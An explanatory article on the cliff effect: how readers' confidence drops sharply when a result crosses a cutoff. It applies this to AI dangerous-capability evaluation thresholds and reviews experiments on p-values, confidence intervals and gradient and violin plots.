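# The cliff effect in dangerous-capability evaluations, and whether showing uncertainty reduces it

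## Capability thresholds, test cutoffs and the cliff effect

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or doing AI research without people. Many of these companies have also specified in advance how capable a model must be before they add stronger safeguards. Readers therefore compare test results with a threshold, and some results fall very close to it. This can lead to what psychologists call the cliff effect, in which a small change in a result greatly changes a reader's confidence because the result crosses a conventional threshold. Researchers have measured the effect in readers of scientific statistics and tested ways of displaying uncertainty that might reduce it. It is less clear whether readers of AI evaluations behave the same way.

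In 2025, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.5 on 45 software problems. The people who compiled the problems estimated that each would take a person more than an hour. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a pass rate above 50%, averaged over ten trials, would count as a sign that the model had reached a level of ability the company was watching for. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45, or 47%, and two more would have put it over the threshold. This result could mean that the model lacks the ability or that it nearly has it, or the test may be too imprecise to show which.

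### From a threat to a safeguard

An evaluation of this kind starts with a threat: who might do harm, by what route, and how a model would help. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put the matter into a formula for cyber attacks and biological weapons. For each route, the expected harm in a year is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm that a success does:

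E[H] = N × P × h

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a model lifts the success rate to 3%, it adds another $50 million. A slightly more helpful model adds slightly more harm, so anyone setting a threshold has to pick a point along a gradual increase. Harm can rise steeply, though, when an attack needs several stages in a row, because the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If those chances are 90%, 90% and 2%, the whole attack has about a 1.6% chance of success. A model that raised only the last chance to 20% would make success ten times as likely.

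Automated AI research fits the formula less well because it has no single route to harm. Anthropic worries that models able to do much of the research could speed up AI progress so much that the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk would no longer work.

After identifying a threat, the developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it will apply stronger safeguards or take other measures. One of Anthropic's thresholds in 2025 was the ability to fully automate the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Wording varies between developers. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyber attacks depends on how much extra harm to expect, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model can meet OpenAI's threshold before it meets Google DeepMind's. Frontier companies promised to set thresholds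 of some sort in the Seoul commitments of 2024, and laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require them.

A job description can't be run as a test, so the developer picks tasks to stand for the threshold and gives each test a cutoff, a score that it will take as a sign that a model may have reached the threshold. Developers tend to call both "thresholds", which hides the gap between them. The 45 software problems, for instance, stood for an intermediate "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model could pass the cutoff on those problems and still fail at much of that work.

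Some cutoffs are also designed only to rule a capability out. For one set of research tasks, Anthropic chose a conservative score below which it could rule out that a model had reached the researcher threshold. Any entry-level researcher should manage most of the tasks, so a model that scores below the cutoff very probably cannot do an entry-level researcher's job. Scoring above it does not establish that a model is dangerous. The model may or may not be able to do the job, and Anthropic then looks more closely.

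A model's test score depends partly on how hard the testers try to bring out its full ability. The prompting, tools and training they use for this are called elicitation, and weak elicitation can leave a capable model below the cutoff. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic tested several versions saved at different points in training, and for many of the dangerous abilities it used the highest score from any version.

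People decide whether a test score leads to a safeguard. At Anthropic in 2025, one team wrote up the findings and another criticised them. Both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the decision. Anthropic has changed how strictly a cutoff binds them. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company stopped relying on prespecified tests in October 2024 and began to require an argument that a model was "sufficiently far" from each capability threshold. Its reason was that fixed tests could miss new risks, or could be triggered well before a model had the ability of real concern. The change made room for judgement about results near a cutoff but set no number for "sufficiently far".

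If a model is judged to have reached the threshold, safeguards follow. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to filter out dangerous exchanges, control who gets access, and secure the model against theft. Some consequences are looser. At the threshold for automated research, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals on a public list of safety projects, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the policy institute GovAI.

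### The line at p = 0.05

Most of what researchers know about how readers respond to cutoffs comes from statistics, where many fields sort findings by whether the p-value is below 0.05. Suppose 400 pupils take a course and their test scores rise by 2.05 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points in the individual changes. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which such an average differs from the true average by chance, is 20 divided by the square root of 400, or 1 point.

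*Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (Helske, Helske and colleagues, 2020) defines the **p-value** as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, assuming there is no effect. The p-value for the course is 0.04, so if the course did nothing, about 4 in 100 such studies would still show an average change at least this far from zero, up or down. People often misread this as a 4% chance that the course does nothing, but calculating that chance requires more than the data.

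The **significance level** is the p-value below which researchers have agreed, before seeing the data, to reject the idea of no effect. The usual level is 0.05. At that level, if 100 studies each tested a different useless course, about five would wrongly find an effect.

A **confidence interval** is a range around the estimate. For a sample this large, the 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side, here from 0.09 to 4.01 points. Over many repeated samples, 95% of the intervals calculated this way contain the true value, but nobody can tell from one interval alone whether it is among them. The interval holds exactly those values that the data would not reject at the 0.05 significance level, so when zero lies just outside it, p is just under 0.05. A reader who checks only whether the interval includes zero is therefore running the same test by eye, which is one reason to doubt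 that intervals stop people from sorting results into significant and non-significant.

If a second study of 400 other pupils found an average gain of 1.88 points, with the same spread, its p-value would be 0.06 and the result would miss the cutoff for significance. The table compares these two results with a stronger and a weaker one.

| Average gain | p-value | 95% confidence interval | Most that the data can favour an effect | Highest confidence, from even odds | Verdict at 0.05 |
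|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.01 | 0.62 to 4.54 | 28 to 1 | 97% | significant |
| 2.05 | 0.04 | 0.09 to 4.01 | 8 to 1 | 89% | significant |
| 1.88 | 0.06 | −0.08 to 3.84 | 6 to 1 | 85% | not significant |
| 1.65 | 0.10 | −0.31 to 3.61 | 4 to 1 | 80% | not significant |

The fourth column gives the probability of the data under the best-fitting effect divided by their probability under no effect. This ratio is e raised to the power z²/2, where z is the gain divided by its standard error. The fifth column gives the resulting confidence of a reader who began at fifty-fifty. Both columns are upper limits because the best-fitting effect is chosen after seeing the data, so a careful reader would be somewhat less confident in every row. Moving from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 lowers this reader's confidence by about four percentage points, roughly half the drop from 0.01 to 0.04, even though no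 significance cutoff lies between 0.01 and 0.04. The studies' results are also consistent with each other. Their estimates differ by 0.17 points, and a test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.90.

The cliff effect is a sharp drop in confidence when a result crosses a cutoff, even though the evidence has barely changed. A reader's confidence might fall from 89% to 40%, for example, when the evidence justifies a fall only to 85%. Helske and colleagues illustrate the effect with a researcher who may report an estimate of 0.11 with a p-value of 0.045 as a real effect, but dismiss an estimate of 0.10 with a p-value of 0.055. The term goes back to Rosenthal and Gaito, who in 1963 measured such a drop among 19 psychology researchers. The effect comes from dichotomous thinking, which means sorting results into two classes and ignoring how far each lies from the cutoff.

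The same calculation applies to the 45 software problems. If they were a random sample from a large pool of similar problems, 21 successes would give a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 61% for the model's pass rate, and the 50% cutoff is well inside that range. Running ten trials on each problem reduces the noise from single attempts, but not the uncertainty from having only 45 problems.

### Belief and action

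A sharp cutoff is not always a mistake. Helske and colleagues trace the two main ways of reading a p-value to two schools of statistics. Ronald Fisher treated it as a graded measure, in which smaller values are stronger evidence against the idea of no effect. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson treated a test as a rule for choosing between two courses of action, designed to keep the rate of wrong choices low over many uses. With a cutoff of 0.05, their rule leads to the same choice for p = 0.049 and p = 0.0001, and to the other choice for p = 0.051. The rule is meant only to make that choice, and readers go wrong when they treat the choice as a measure of how strong the evidence was.

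A **jump in belief** is an abrupt change in what a reader thinks is true when a result crosses a line. It differs from a **jump in action**, which is an abrupt change in what a rule requires at that line, whatever anyone believes. For example, a lift with a limit of 630 kilograms won't move when it is carrying 640. Its engineers don't think the cable becomes dangerous between those two weights. They had to set the limit somewhere, and they set it well below the weight that worried them.

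Rules that change abruptly at a cutoff are practical because people can plan for them, outsiders can check whether a company followed them, and a company under commercial pressure finds it harder to argue its way around them once the score is in. Anterola and colleagues make a related case for shared minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit. They argue that when nobody can verify a threshold, a company can defend almost any speed of release while claiming to keep the same promises as its competitors, who then face pressure to match its speed.

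These merits don't depend on the danger itself rising suddenly at the threshold. Anthropic wrote that its three levels of research automation have no "bright line" where the threats become concerning, though it expected very high risk by default at the top level. It still tied different safeguards to different levels. A rule may therefore require a sudden change in action when a model crosses a threshold, even if the crossing doesn't justify a sudden change in how dangerous people believe the model is.

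Crossing a threshold may not require new safeguards or mean that the risk is high. The checkpoint behind the 45 software problems was mainly meant to prompt Anthropic to have a certain standard of security in place, and the company was already releasing Opus 4.5 under that standard. Had the model solved 23 problems, little would have had to change except, perhaps, a reader's opinion of it. Later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models was low, but still found it plausible that the models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

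Confusing the jump in belief with the jump in required action can do harm in either direction. A reader who sees "below the threshold" may take a near miss as evidence that the model is safe. An official who has learned that 49% and 51% are almost the same result may wonder why 51% should trigger expensive safeguards, and if the threshold is waived at 51%, it can be waived again at 53%. A display that makes readers' beliefs change more gradually around the threshold might therefore weaken a rule that was meant to be sharp. This is a conjecture, and experiments that ask readers only how confident they feel cannot settle it.

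No published experiment appears to have shown people capability reports with scores on either side of a cutoff and measured what they concluded. We therefore have to rely on related research to answer three questions. The first is whether trained readers show a cliff at p = 0.05, and if so, how many of them do and how steep it is. The second is whether the cliff shrinks when they see the uncertainty drawn, for example as a band of colour that fades toward its ends. The third is whether findings about a statistical convention also apply to capability thresholds, where the cutoff may serve only to rule an ability out, the score depends on elicitation, and some readers have to decide what to do next. If they don't, the findings would still hold for p-values but would be much less useful to anyone writing a capability report.

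## The experiments that found a drop in confidence at p = 0.05

In 1963, Rosenthal and Gaito questioned nine members of a psychology faculty and ten graduate students. Each saw 14 p-values between 0.001 and 0.90, for studies of 10 people and of 100, and rated their confidence from 0 (none) to 5 (extreme). The wording did not make it entirely clear what the confidence was in. In *Comparing researchers' degree of dichotomous thinking using frequentist versus Bayesian null hypothesis testing*, Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2024) assume that Rosenthal and Gaito meant confidence that the effect was real.

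As p rose, confidence fell quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly along a decreasing exponential curve, with an extra drop just after 0.05. According to a review of these experiments on the website The Research, *Hypothesis testing and confidence interval misinterpretations among psychology researchers and students*, 84% of participants lost more confidence between 0.05 and 0.10 than between 0.10 and 0.15. That figure alone is weak evidence of an extra drop, because confidence that follows an exponential curve also falls more over the earlier interval. Lecoutre, Poitevineau and Lecoutre point out in *An experimental study of the uses and misuses of null hypothesis significance tests* (1999) that participants believed a result at 0.05 about as much as one at 0.03. This is better evidence, because a smooth exponential curve would have fallen between those two values.

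Kenneth Beauchamp and Richard May repeated the experiment a year later with 20 people and reported no cliff at any p-value. Rosenthal and Gaito obtained the longer version of the report and disagreed. It showed higher confidence at 0.05 than at 0.03, even though a lower p-value is stronger evidence, but with so few people this could be chance. Rosenthal and Gaito also noticed that Beauchamp and May had treated the main effects in the 1963 paper as non-significant when the p-value was 0.06.

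Nanette Nelson, Robert Rosenthal and Ralph Rosnow ran a larger replication in 1986. They showed 20 p-values to 85 academic psychologists, used the same scale, and found cliffs at both 0.05 and 0.10. The psychologists were also more confident when the effect or sample was larger and when the study repeated an earlier one. The 1986 paper is the only surviving source for a 1972 conference talk by Minturn, Lansky and Dember, who had questioned 51 psychology graduates and reported cliffs at 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, the round numbers researchers customarily use to sort their results.

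### A cliff made by averaging

These early studies reported average confidence, which can drop sharply at 0.05 even when most participants' confidence doesn't. Jacques Poitevineau and Bruno Lecoutre made this objection in a 2001 paper arguing that the 0.05 cliff may be overstated. They repeated the experiment with 18 psychology researchers and found the usual drop in the average, but individual responses varied. Ten people's confidence followed an exponential curve, and four people's fell in a straight line. The other four were all-or-none readers, who had very high confidence below 0.05 and almost none above it. Lecoutre and colleagues concluded that this minority was largely responsible for the cliff in the average.

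For example, in a made-up group of ten readers, eight lose five points of confidence at every step and two are all-or-none readers.

| p-value | Each of the eight gradual readers | Each of the two all-or-none readers | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 80% | 95% | 83% |
| 0.04 | 75% | 95% | 79% |
| 0.06 | 70% | 5% | 57% |
| 0.08 | 65% | 5% | 53% |

The average falls by 4 points, then 22, then 4. The 22-point drop, across p = 0.05, is the average of eight people who lost 5 points and two who lost 90. Ten readers who each answered 83, 79, 57 and 53 would produce the same averages, but all ten would have a cliff. A better way of presenting results has to change the minds of two people with an extreme habit in the mixed group, but make a moderate difference to everybody in the uniform group.

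Eighteen people are too few to show how common each type of reader is. In *Dichotomous thinking*, Lai (2010) had 258 people who had published in psychology and medical journals rate the strength of the evidence from 0 to 100 at eight p-values, for two sample sizes. Lai measured each person's cliff by dividing the fall in their rating between 0.04 and 0.06 by the average of the falls from 0.02 to 0.04 and from 0.06 to 0.08. In the made-up group, this ratio is 1 for each gradual reader and 5.5 for the average curve.

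Lai then sorted people by hand, using the ratio and the overall shape of each curve. Among the 172 who saw p-values, only 4% were all-or-none readers. Another 17% had what Lai called a moderate cliff, meaning that their ratings declined gradually on both sides of 0.05 but dropped sharply across it. Averaging can't have produced these cliffs, because they appeared in individual answers. About a third followed an exponential curve, a little under a quarter followed a straight line, and roughly a fifth fitted none of the types.

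The other 86 people saw the same results drawn as confidence intervals, which many reformers had recommended to stop people reading results this way. In Lai's summary, 32% of them showed a cliff, against 23% of those who saw p-values (a count from the figures in the full paper gives 21%). With groups of this size, a gap of nine points could easily be chance. Lai also recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random. The result is therefore only weak evidence that intervals make the cliff worse, though it is good evidence that they don't remove it.

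Rink Hoekstra, Addie Johnson and Henk Kiers found a similar result in 2012 when they showed both p-values and confidence intervals to each of 65 PhD students in Dutch psychology departments. The students estimated the probability that an effect existed. With p-values, their average estimates, read off the published chart, were about 91.5% at p = 0.02, 85% at 0.04 and 71% at 0.06. By the calculation used earlier for the pupils' test scores, the evidence weakens slightly more between 0.02 and 0.04 than between 0.04 and 0.06, yet the students' confidence fell more than twice as far over the second step. With confidence intervals, it fell 17 points between 0.04 and 0.06, compared with 14 for p-values. These averages don't show how many of the students had a cliff.

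### The same evidence as a Bayes factor

If the cliff comes from the convention attached to 0.05, it should shrink when readers see the same evidence on a scale with a weaker convention. Muradchanian and colleagues tested this with Bayes factors. A **Bayes factor** is the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none. A Bayes factor of 6 means the data are six times as probable if there is an effect. At 1 they are equally probable either way, and below 1 they are more probable if there is no effect.

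The earlier table of p-values gave similar ratios, but those were upper limits. A Bayes factor is lower because it averages over the effect sizes that seemed possible beforehand, many of which predict the data badly.

The participants imagined an experiment with two groups of 250 people. Some saw ten one-sided p-values, which count only differences in the expected direction. Others saw the Bayes factors for the same data. A p-value of 0.016 matched a Bayes factor of 1.87, 0.032 matched 1.03, and 0.065 matched 0.57. Someone who began at even odds should therefore be about 65% confident at 0.016, 51% at 0.032 and 36% at 0.065. Confidence should fall by about 14 points at each step, although only the second step crosses 0.05. The data barely favour either side at 0.032, which most journals would call significant. Different assumptions about the likely size of the effect would change these numbers,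 but they wouldn't create an extra drop at 0.05.

Muradchanian and colleagues wrote to 5,399 academics, and 139 of them completed the survey and knew at least something about both p-values and Bayes factors. Two of the researchers sorted the answers into types without knowing which measure each person had seen. They set aside 11 people whose answers fitted no type. Of the rest, 27 of the 68 who saw p-values (40%) had a cliff, compared with 7 of the 60 who saw Bayes factors (12%). The 95% range for the difference was 13 to 41 percentage points.

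Nine of the 11 people excluded had seen Bayes factors, so excluding them might explain part of the gap. If all nine had cliffs, and neither of the two excluded p-value readers did, the shares would be 23% and 39%, a much smaller difference. Sorting curves by eye is also inexact. The two researchers initially agreed on 113 of the 139 people and settled the others by discussion.

Of the 68 p-value readers, 27 showed a cliff. Only one of these was all-or-none, and the other 26 were moderate. A few extreme readers therefore can't account for these results, although Poitevineau and Lecoutre were right that an average can mislead.

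In the same experiment, some people saw all ten numbers on one page, in order, and others saw them one at a time in random order. Muradchanian and colleagues thought that people who could see their own pattern might notice a cliff and correct it. Cliffs appeared in 20% of the one-page group and 33% of the other group, but the test was inconclusive. The true difference could plausibly be anything from slightly more cliffs in the one-page group to 28 percentage points fewer. The question still matters in practice because someone reading a study or a test report usually sees a single result, with no series to compare it with.

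Bayes factors may develop a cliff effect too. Muradchanian and colleagues expect dichotomous interpretations of them to become more common, because the habit of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is deeply ingrained in academic culture. Researchers already attach verbal labels to Bayes factors at values such as 3 and 10. If journals began to require a Bayes factor above 10, readers' confidence might well come to drop sharply below that value.

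### Questions about the data, the truth and a choice

In the experiments described so far, people reported how confident they felt. McShane and Gal (2016), in *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, instead asked members of the editorial boards of three psychology journals what they concluded, and their answers depended heavily on which question they were asked.

The 54 members of the *Psychological Science* editorial board read about terminal cancer patients who wrote every day either about their blessings or about other people's misfortunes. The patients who wrote about blessings lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis, and the others lived 7.5. The editors saw the study once with a p-value of 0.01 and once with 0.27, and had to pick the most accurate summary of the results each time.

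Editorial board members at *Cognition* (31 people) and *Social Psychological and Personality Science* (33) read about a study in which 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B, with a p-value of 0.01 or 0.26. They first said which drug was more likely to help a new patient from the same population, and then which one they would take themselves to maximise their chance of recovery. The table gives the share who picked the group or drug that did better in the study.

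| Question | Journal board | p = 0.01 | p = 0.26 or 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in the study? | Psychological Science | 87% | 17% |
| Which drug is likelier to help a new patient? | Cognition | 87% | 35% |
| Which drug is likelier to help a new patient? | Social Psychological and Personality Science | 88% | 15% |
| Which drug would you take? | Cognition | 97% | 65% |
| Which drug would you take? | Social Psychological and Personality Science | 88% | 58% |

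The answers about the cancer patients are the strangest, since 8.2 months is longer than 7.5 whatever the p-value. Critics called the question a trick because readers of research naturally assume they are being asked about patients in general. McShane and Gal replied that this was their point, since the mere presence of a p-value made trained readers think about significance when nobody had asked about it. They also gave other groups of researchers a version that began "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study", and the share of correct answers still dropped substantially.

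Answers to the question about a new patient are harder to mark right or wrong. Editors could say that nobody could determine which drug was likelier to help, which is defensible because a single study never settles the matter. That reasoning applies equally at both p-values, yet only about one editor in eight chose this answer at p = 0.01, compared with around half at p = 0.26. Switching from "Drug A" to "equally likely", as 10% of the *Cognition* board and 30% of the other board did, was a clearer mistake because it treated a lack of significance as evidence that the drugs were the same. Someone with no prior view about the two drugs should put the chance that Drug A is better at about 87% when the p-value is 0.26.

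Many editors returned to Drug A when they were asked to choose a drug. McShane and Gal attribute this to the question shifting editors' attention from significance to the simpler matter of which drug looked better. The Research suggests another explanation: an editor might consistently believe that the evidence is inconclusive and still choose Drug A, since there is no reason to prefer Drug B. The published figures can't distinguish between these explanations. The choice was also unusually easy because the question mentioned no difference in price or side effects. Even weak evidence is then enough reason to pick a drug, but it might not be if Drug A were expensive.

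The editors in McShane and Gal's study showed dichotomous thinking, but their answers can't show whether confidence drops specifically at 0.05, because 0.27 is far from 0.01 and any careful reader should be less confident at the higher value. A 2018 study by Rolf Ulrich and Jeff Miller tested p-values much closer to 0.05. They asked 1,200 psychologists whether a PhD student should submit a finding for publication or repeat the experiment first, and each psychologist saw one of four p-values. Among the 610 who attended a large conference on experimental psychology, 10% recommended submission at p = 0.0532 and 35% at p = 0.0432, and smaller p-values raised support only a little further. Among the other 590, who were members of the German Psychological Society, support rose almost steadily as p fell, with no obvious cliff.

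The conference-goers may have understood the evidence. If journals tend to reject papers with p-values above 0.05, an adviser has good reason to send the student back to the laboratory at 0.0532. Advice can therefore change sharply at 0.05 even if the adviser's belief doesn't.

### Does expertise help?

Muradchanian and colleagues expected people with less statistical expertise to show more cliffs, whereas McShane and Gal suspected that training might be part of the cause, because it puts so much emphasis on significance tests. In Muradchanian and colleagues' sample, cliffs were about equally common among PhD students and senior researchers, but only eight participants were students, too few to settle the question.

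Lecoutre and colleagues reported a stronger test that included professional statisticians. The participants were 25 statisticians from pharmaceutical companies and 20 psychology researchers. They read about a drug trial with 15 patients in each group and were told how large an effect experts would consider clinically interesting. In some versions, the effect was large but not significant, or significant but small. The statisticians behaved much like the psychologists overall, and they misread non-significant results in particular. The psychologists were more easily swayed by a significant result, and nearly half of them ignored the experts' standard when they saw one.

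McShane and Gal later asked authors from a leading statistics journal questions like those about the two drugs. *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* (2017) reports that statisticians too tend to interpret evidence according to which side of 0.05 the p-value falls on. Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, two statisticians who commented on the paper, wrote that some respondents treated the whole range from 0.05 to 0.15 as the threshold. Gelman's *Some natural solutions to the p-value communication problem* (2017) quotes their diagnosis that both researchers and statisticians habitually demand more certainty than their data can supply.

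The cliff effect is therefore real, and expertise doesn't remove it, but it is far from universal. In the three studies that examined individual answers to p-values, between about a fifth and two fifths of participants showed a sharp drop in confidence at 0.05, and in the two larger studies most of those drops were moderate. The participants were mainly psychologists judging invented results, often with little information beyond the p-value and the sample size. Helske and colleagues cite this narrow range of participants as a reason for caution in applying the results to other researchers. There is even more reason for caution in applying them to readers who have never learned to look for 0.05.

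## Five ways of showing the same result: text, intervals, gradients and violins

The cliff effect persisted with confidence intervals in the experiments by Lai and by Hoekstra, Johnson and Kiers. Both experiments used the usual drawing, a bar with definite ends. Helske and colleagues tested whether drawings with softer ends would reduce the effect, and they looked for participants both in and outside psychology. Their first experiment had 113 researchers: 21 in statistics or machine learning, 34 in visualization or human-computer interaction, 32 in the social sciences and humanities, and 26 in the physical and life sciences.

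The participants imagined that a random sample of Swedish adults had taken a new medication for a week. They each judged eight results, with p-values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, in each of four formats. The results appeared one at a time, in an order that varied from person to person. For each one, participants rated how confident they were that the medication increased body weight, using a slider that ran from "Zero confidence" to "Full confidence". The slider recorded 100 positions but displayed no numbers.

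### What the participants saw

Some participants saw results for a sample of 50 people and others for a sample of 200, both with a standard deviation of 3. In the larger sample, a p-value of 0.04 corresponds to an average gain of about 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.86. At p = 0.06, the gain is only slightly smaller, at 0.40, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.82.

The text format listed the average, the two ends of the 95% interval and the exact p-value. No other format showed participants the p-value.

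The classic interval was a vertical line with a short horizontal cap at each end and a mark for the average. When p rises from 0.04 to 0.06, the lower cap moves from just above zero to just below it, and the whole line shifts by less than a twentieth of its length.

In the gradient plot, a solid green rectangle covered the 95% interval. Beyond it, the colour faded through 49 thin bands to a very pale green at the ends of the 99.9% interval. These faded ends made the figure about 1.7 times as long as the classic interval.

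The violin plot used the same fading colours but also varied in width. It was widest at the average and narrowed outward, following the bell-shaped curve used to calculate the interval. The violin's width at zero is about 12% of its maximum at p = 0.04 and about 17% at p = 0.06, so a reader sees a slight difference in thickness.

The fifth format, a stepped violin, appeared only in the second experiment. It replaced the smooth fade with five blocks of colour, which ended at the limits of the 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 99.9% intervals.

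### Confidence on either side of 0.05

Helske and colleagues measured the cliff as average confidence at p = 0.04 minus average confidence at p = 0.06. The table gives this drop in points out of 100, along with the median drop, which comes from the analysis file they published with the data, and the estimates from their statistical model.

| Format | Average drop | Median drop | Model estimate | 95% range for the estimate |
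|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text with p-value | 19 | 11 | 23 | 18 to 28 |
| Classic interval | 23 | 17 | 29 | 25 to 34 |
| Gradient plot | 10 | 8 | 15 | 10 to 20 |
| Violin plot | 13 | 10 | 15 | 11 to 20 |

The model used the answers at all eight p-values and let confidence follow a different slope on each side of 0.05. It then estimated the drop for a participant with average habits, not the average drop across all participants, which is one reason its figures are higher. Given the model, the classic interval almost certainly produced a larger drop than the text, and both produced larger drops than the gradient and violin plots. The drops for the gradient and violin plots were indistinguishable.

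The new formats look less impressive when compared by median. The median drop was 11 points with text, 10 with the violin and 17 with the classic interval. The average for text is much higher than its median because some people had very large drops, the same problem that Poitevineau and Lecoutre found in earlier averages. So compared with text, the violin seems to have helped mainly by making these extreme drops rarer or smaller. Compared with the classic interval, it also helped the typical participant. No format worked for everyone, and even with the violin, two or three people lost more than 60 points.

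Helske and colleagues didn't test why a picture of an interval did worse than a line of text containing the p-value. A likely reason is that the picture gave people one obvious thing to check, whether the end of the line had crossed zero. People reading the text could at least see that 0.04 and 0.06 are similar numbers. The other answers fit this explanation. As p rose from 0.001 to 0.04, confidence changed less with the classic interval than with any other format, and then it fell furthest, as it would if people treated all intervals clear of zero as much the same.

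Correll and Gleicher (2014), in *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, argued that bars with definite ends encourage an "all or nothing" reading, in which a value is either inside the bar or outside it. Ten of Helske and colleagues' participants raised the same worry about the classic interval. Even so, participants ranked the classic interval about level with the violin as their favourite format and usually put text last, so a format's popularity is a poor guide to how large a cliff it produces.

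The gradient and violin plots probably did better because their coloured area covers zero at both p = 0.04 and p = 0.06. The area extends to the ends of the 99.9% interval, so it covers zero at every p-value above 0.001. Only the shade at zero changes. At p = 0.04, zero is about a fifth of the way through the fading bands, and at p = 0.06 it is inside the solid green. Correll and Gleicher, whose design Helske and colleagues adapted, pointed out that people can distinguish only a few levels of transparency. They considered this an advantage because it discourages comparisons more precise than the data allow.

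Participants could still find the 95% boundary if they looked for it, though, which may explain much of the cliff that remained. Nine of them mentioned that it was hard to make out in the gradient plot. Helske and colleagues marked the boundary in every format to make the comparison fair, and they suggest testing plots without it. Because their experiment blurred the boundary but never removed it, it can't show whether removing it would eliminate the cliff.

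### How large a drop is reasonable?

Part of each drop is justified, because the evidence is weaker at 0.06 than at 0.04. One way to allow for this is to estimate how far confidence would have fallen if it had continued at the rate seen on one side of 0.05 or the other. The slopes in Helske and colleagues' model imply a fall of roughly 2 to 7 points, depending on the format and the side. Subtracting 5 points from every estimate leaves an excess drop of about 24 points for the classic interval, 18 for text, and 10 for the gradient and violin. On this calculation, the gradient and violin reduced the classic interval's cliff by more than half.

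The evidence justifies an even smaller fall. If participants had no prior opinion and took the question literally, as asking whether the true average effect was above zero, their confidence should have been 1 − p/2, which is 98% at p = 0.04 and 97% at p = 0.06. At p = 0.8 it should still have been 60%, because the estimate was slightly positive, but it was actually around 5%. In an online discussion of Helske and colleagues' experiment, one commenter found this baffling, since a high p-value only means that the direction of the effect is uncertain. Another guessed that participants had instead answered whether there was a *meaningful* increase in weight.

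The instructions may also explain some of the measured drop, because they described the left end of the slider as "zero confidence in claiming a positive effect". A researcher can think that an effect is more likely positive than negative and still feel unable to claim it when p is above 0.05. Some of the drop might therefore be a jump in what researchers were willing to claim rather than in what they believed. Similarly, the psychologists who advised a PhD student whether to submit a paper may have shown a jump in their advice but not in their beliefs.

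Others in the discussion criticised subjective confidence as a measure because its meaning is unclear. They proposed telling participants beforehand how likely various effects were, showing them the data, asking whether they would bet on a positive effect, and comparing their answers with the best possible choice. One researcher replied that confidence is the standard measure of the cliff effect, and that a yes-or-no bet would hide the gradual differences the experiment was meant to find.

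### The participants and their instructions

Helske and colleagues recruited people by email and through social media, including a discussion group for researchers who oppose dichotomous readings of statistics. They expect that their volunteers showed a smaller cliff effect than researchers in general would. This seems plausible, but the difference between formats might not be the same in other groups. Everyone saw all four formats, and a volunteer who followed the debate could easily have guessed which ones the researchers hoped would do better.

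The results by field are a reason to take this seriously. The table shows the model's estimated drops, again in points.

| Field | Text | Classic interval | Gradient | Violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics and machine learning | 31 | 41 | 21 | 21 |
| Visualization and human-computer interaction | 21 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| Social sciences and humanities | 24 | 28 | 12 | 14 |
| Physical and life sciences | 20 | 26 | 20 | 17 |

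The gradient plot did best among visualization researchers. Among physical and life scientists, it did no better than text, though somewhat better than the classic interval. Each group is small, and the 95% range for most of these estimates extends about 8 points either way, so the differences between fields may be partly due to chance. If they are real, a gradient plot might do little for readers who have never seen one. The statisticians and machine learning researchers had the largest drop in every format, which is further evidence that training doesn't remove the cliff.

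Many participants also became more confident as the evidence got weaker, which makes little sense. A rise in one person's confidence cancels out a fall in someone else's, so a confusing format could appear to remove the cliff. With the gradient plot, 6% of participants became more confident by over 20 points between p = 0.04 and p = 0.06, compared with 1% for the classic interval. Helske and colleagues checked the effect of this by removing every set of answers that clearly rose with p overall, or that rose by more than 20 points from one p-value to the next. The estimated drops increased to 26 points for text, 32 for the classic interval, 17 for the gradient and 18 for the violin. The gradient and violin drops were still roughly half the classic interval's, so confusion can't account for most of their advantage.

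In a pilot study, people thought the violin showed the individual measurements, as violin plots usually do. Helske and colleagues therefore added an explanation of how to read it, and for fairness they explained the other formats too. They think the cliffs would have been larger without these explanations. The explanations may also have helped people most with the unfamiliar formats, in which case a violin in a report without an explanation would help less than it did in this study. Seventeen participants said that violins might require training.

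These checks support the fairly narrow conclusion that, among volunteers who understood statistics and had just read an explanation, softer drawings roughly halved the drop in stated confidence compared with the classic interval. The reduction compared with text was smaller and, judging by the medians, seems to have come largely from a minority of people.

### Comparing two groups

In the second experiment, 37 researchers compared people who took a medication with people who took a placebo and judged whether the medication reduced body weight. Each group had its own interval, so the screen showed two intervals and no zero to compare them with. The stepped violin replaced text as one of the formats.

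| Format | Average drop | Model estimate | 95% range for the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic interval | 7 | 11 | 4 to 17 |
| Gradient plot | 1 | 4 | −2 to 10 |
| Smooth violin | 1 | −2 | −9 to 5 |
| Stepped violin | 6 | 7 | 0 to 14 |

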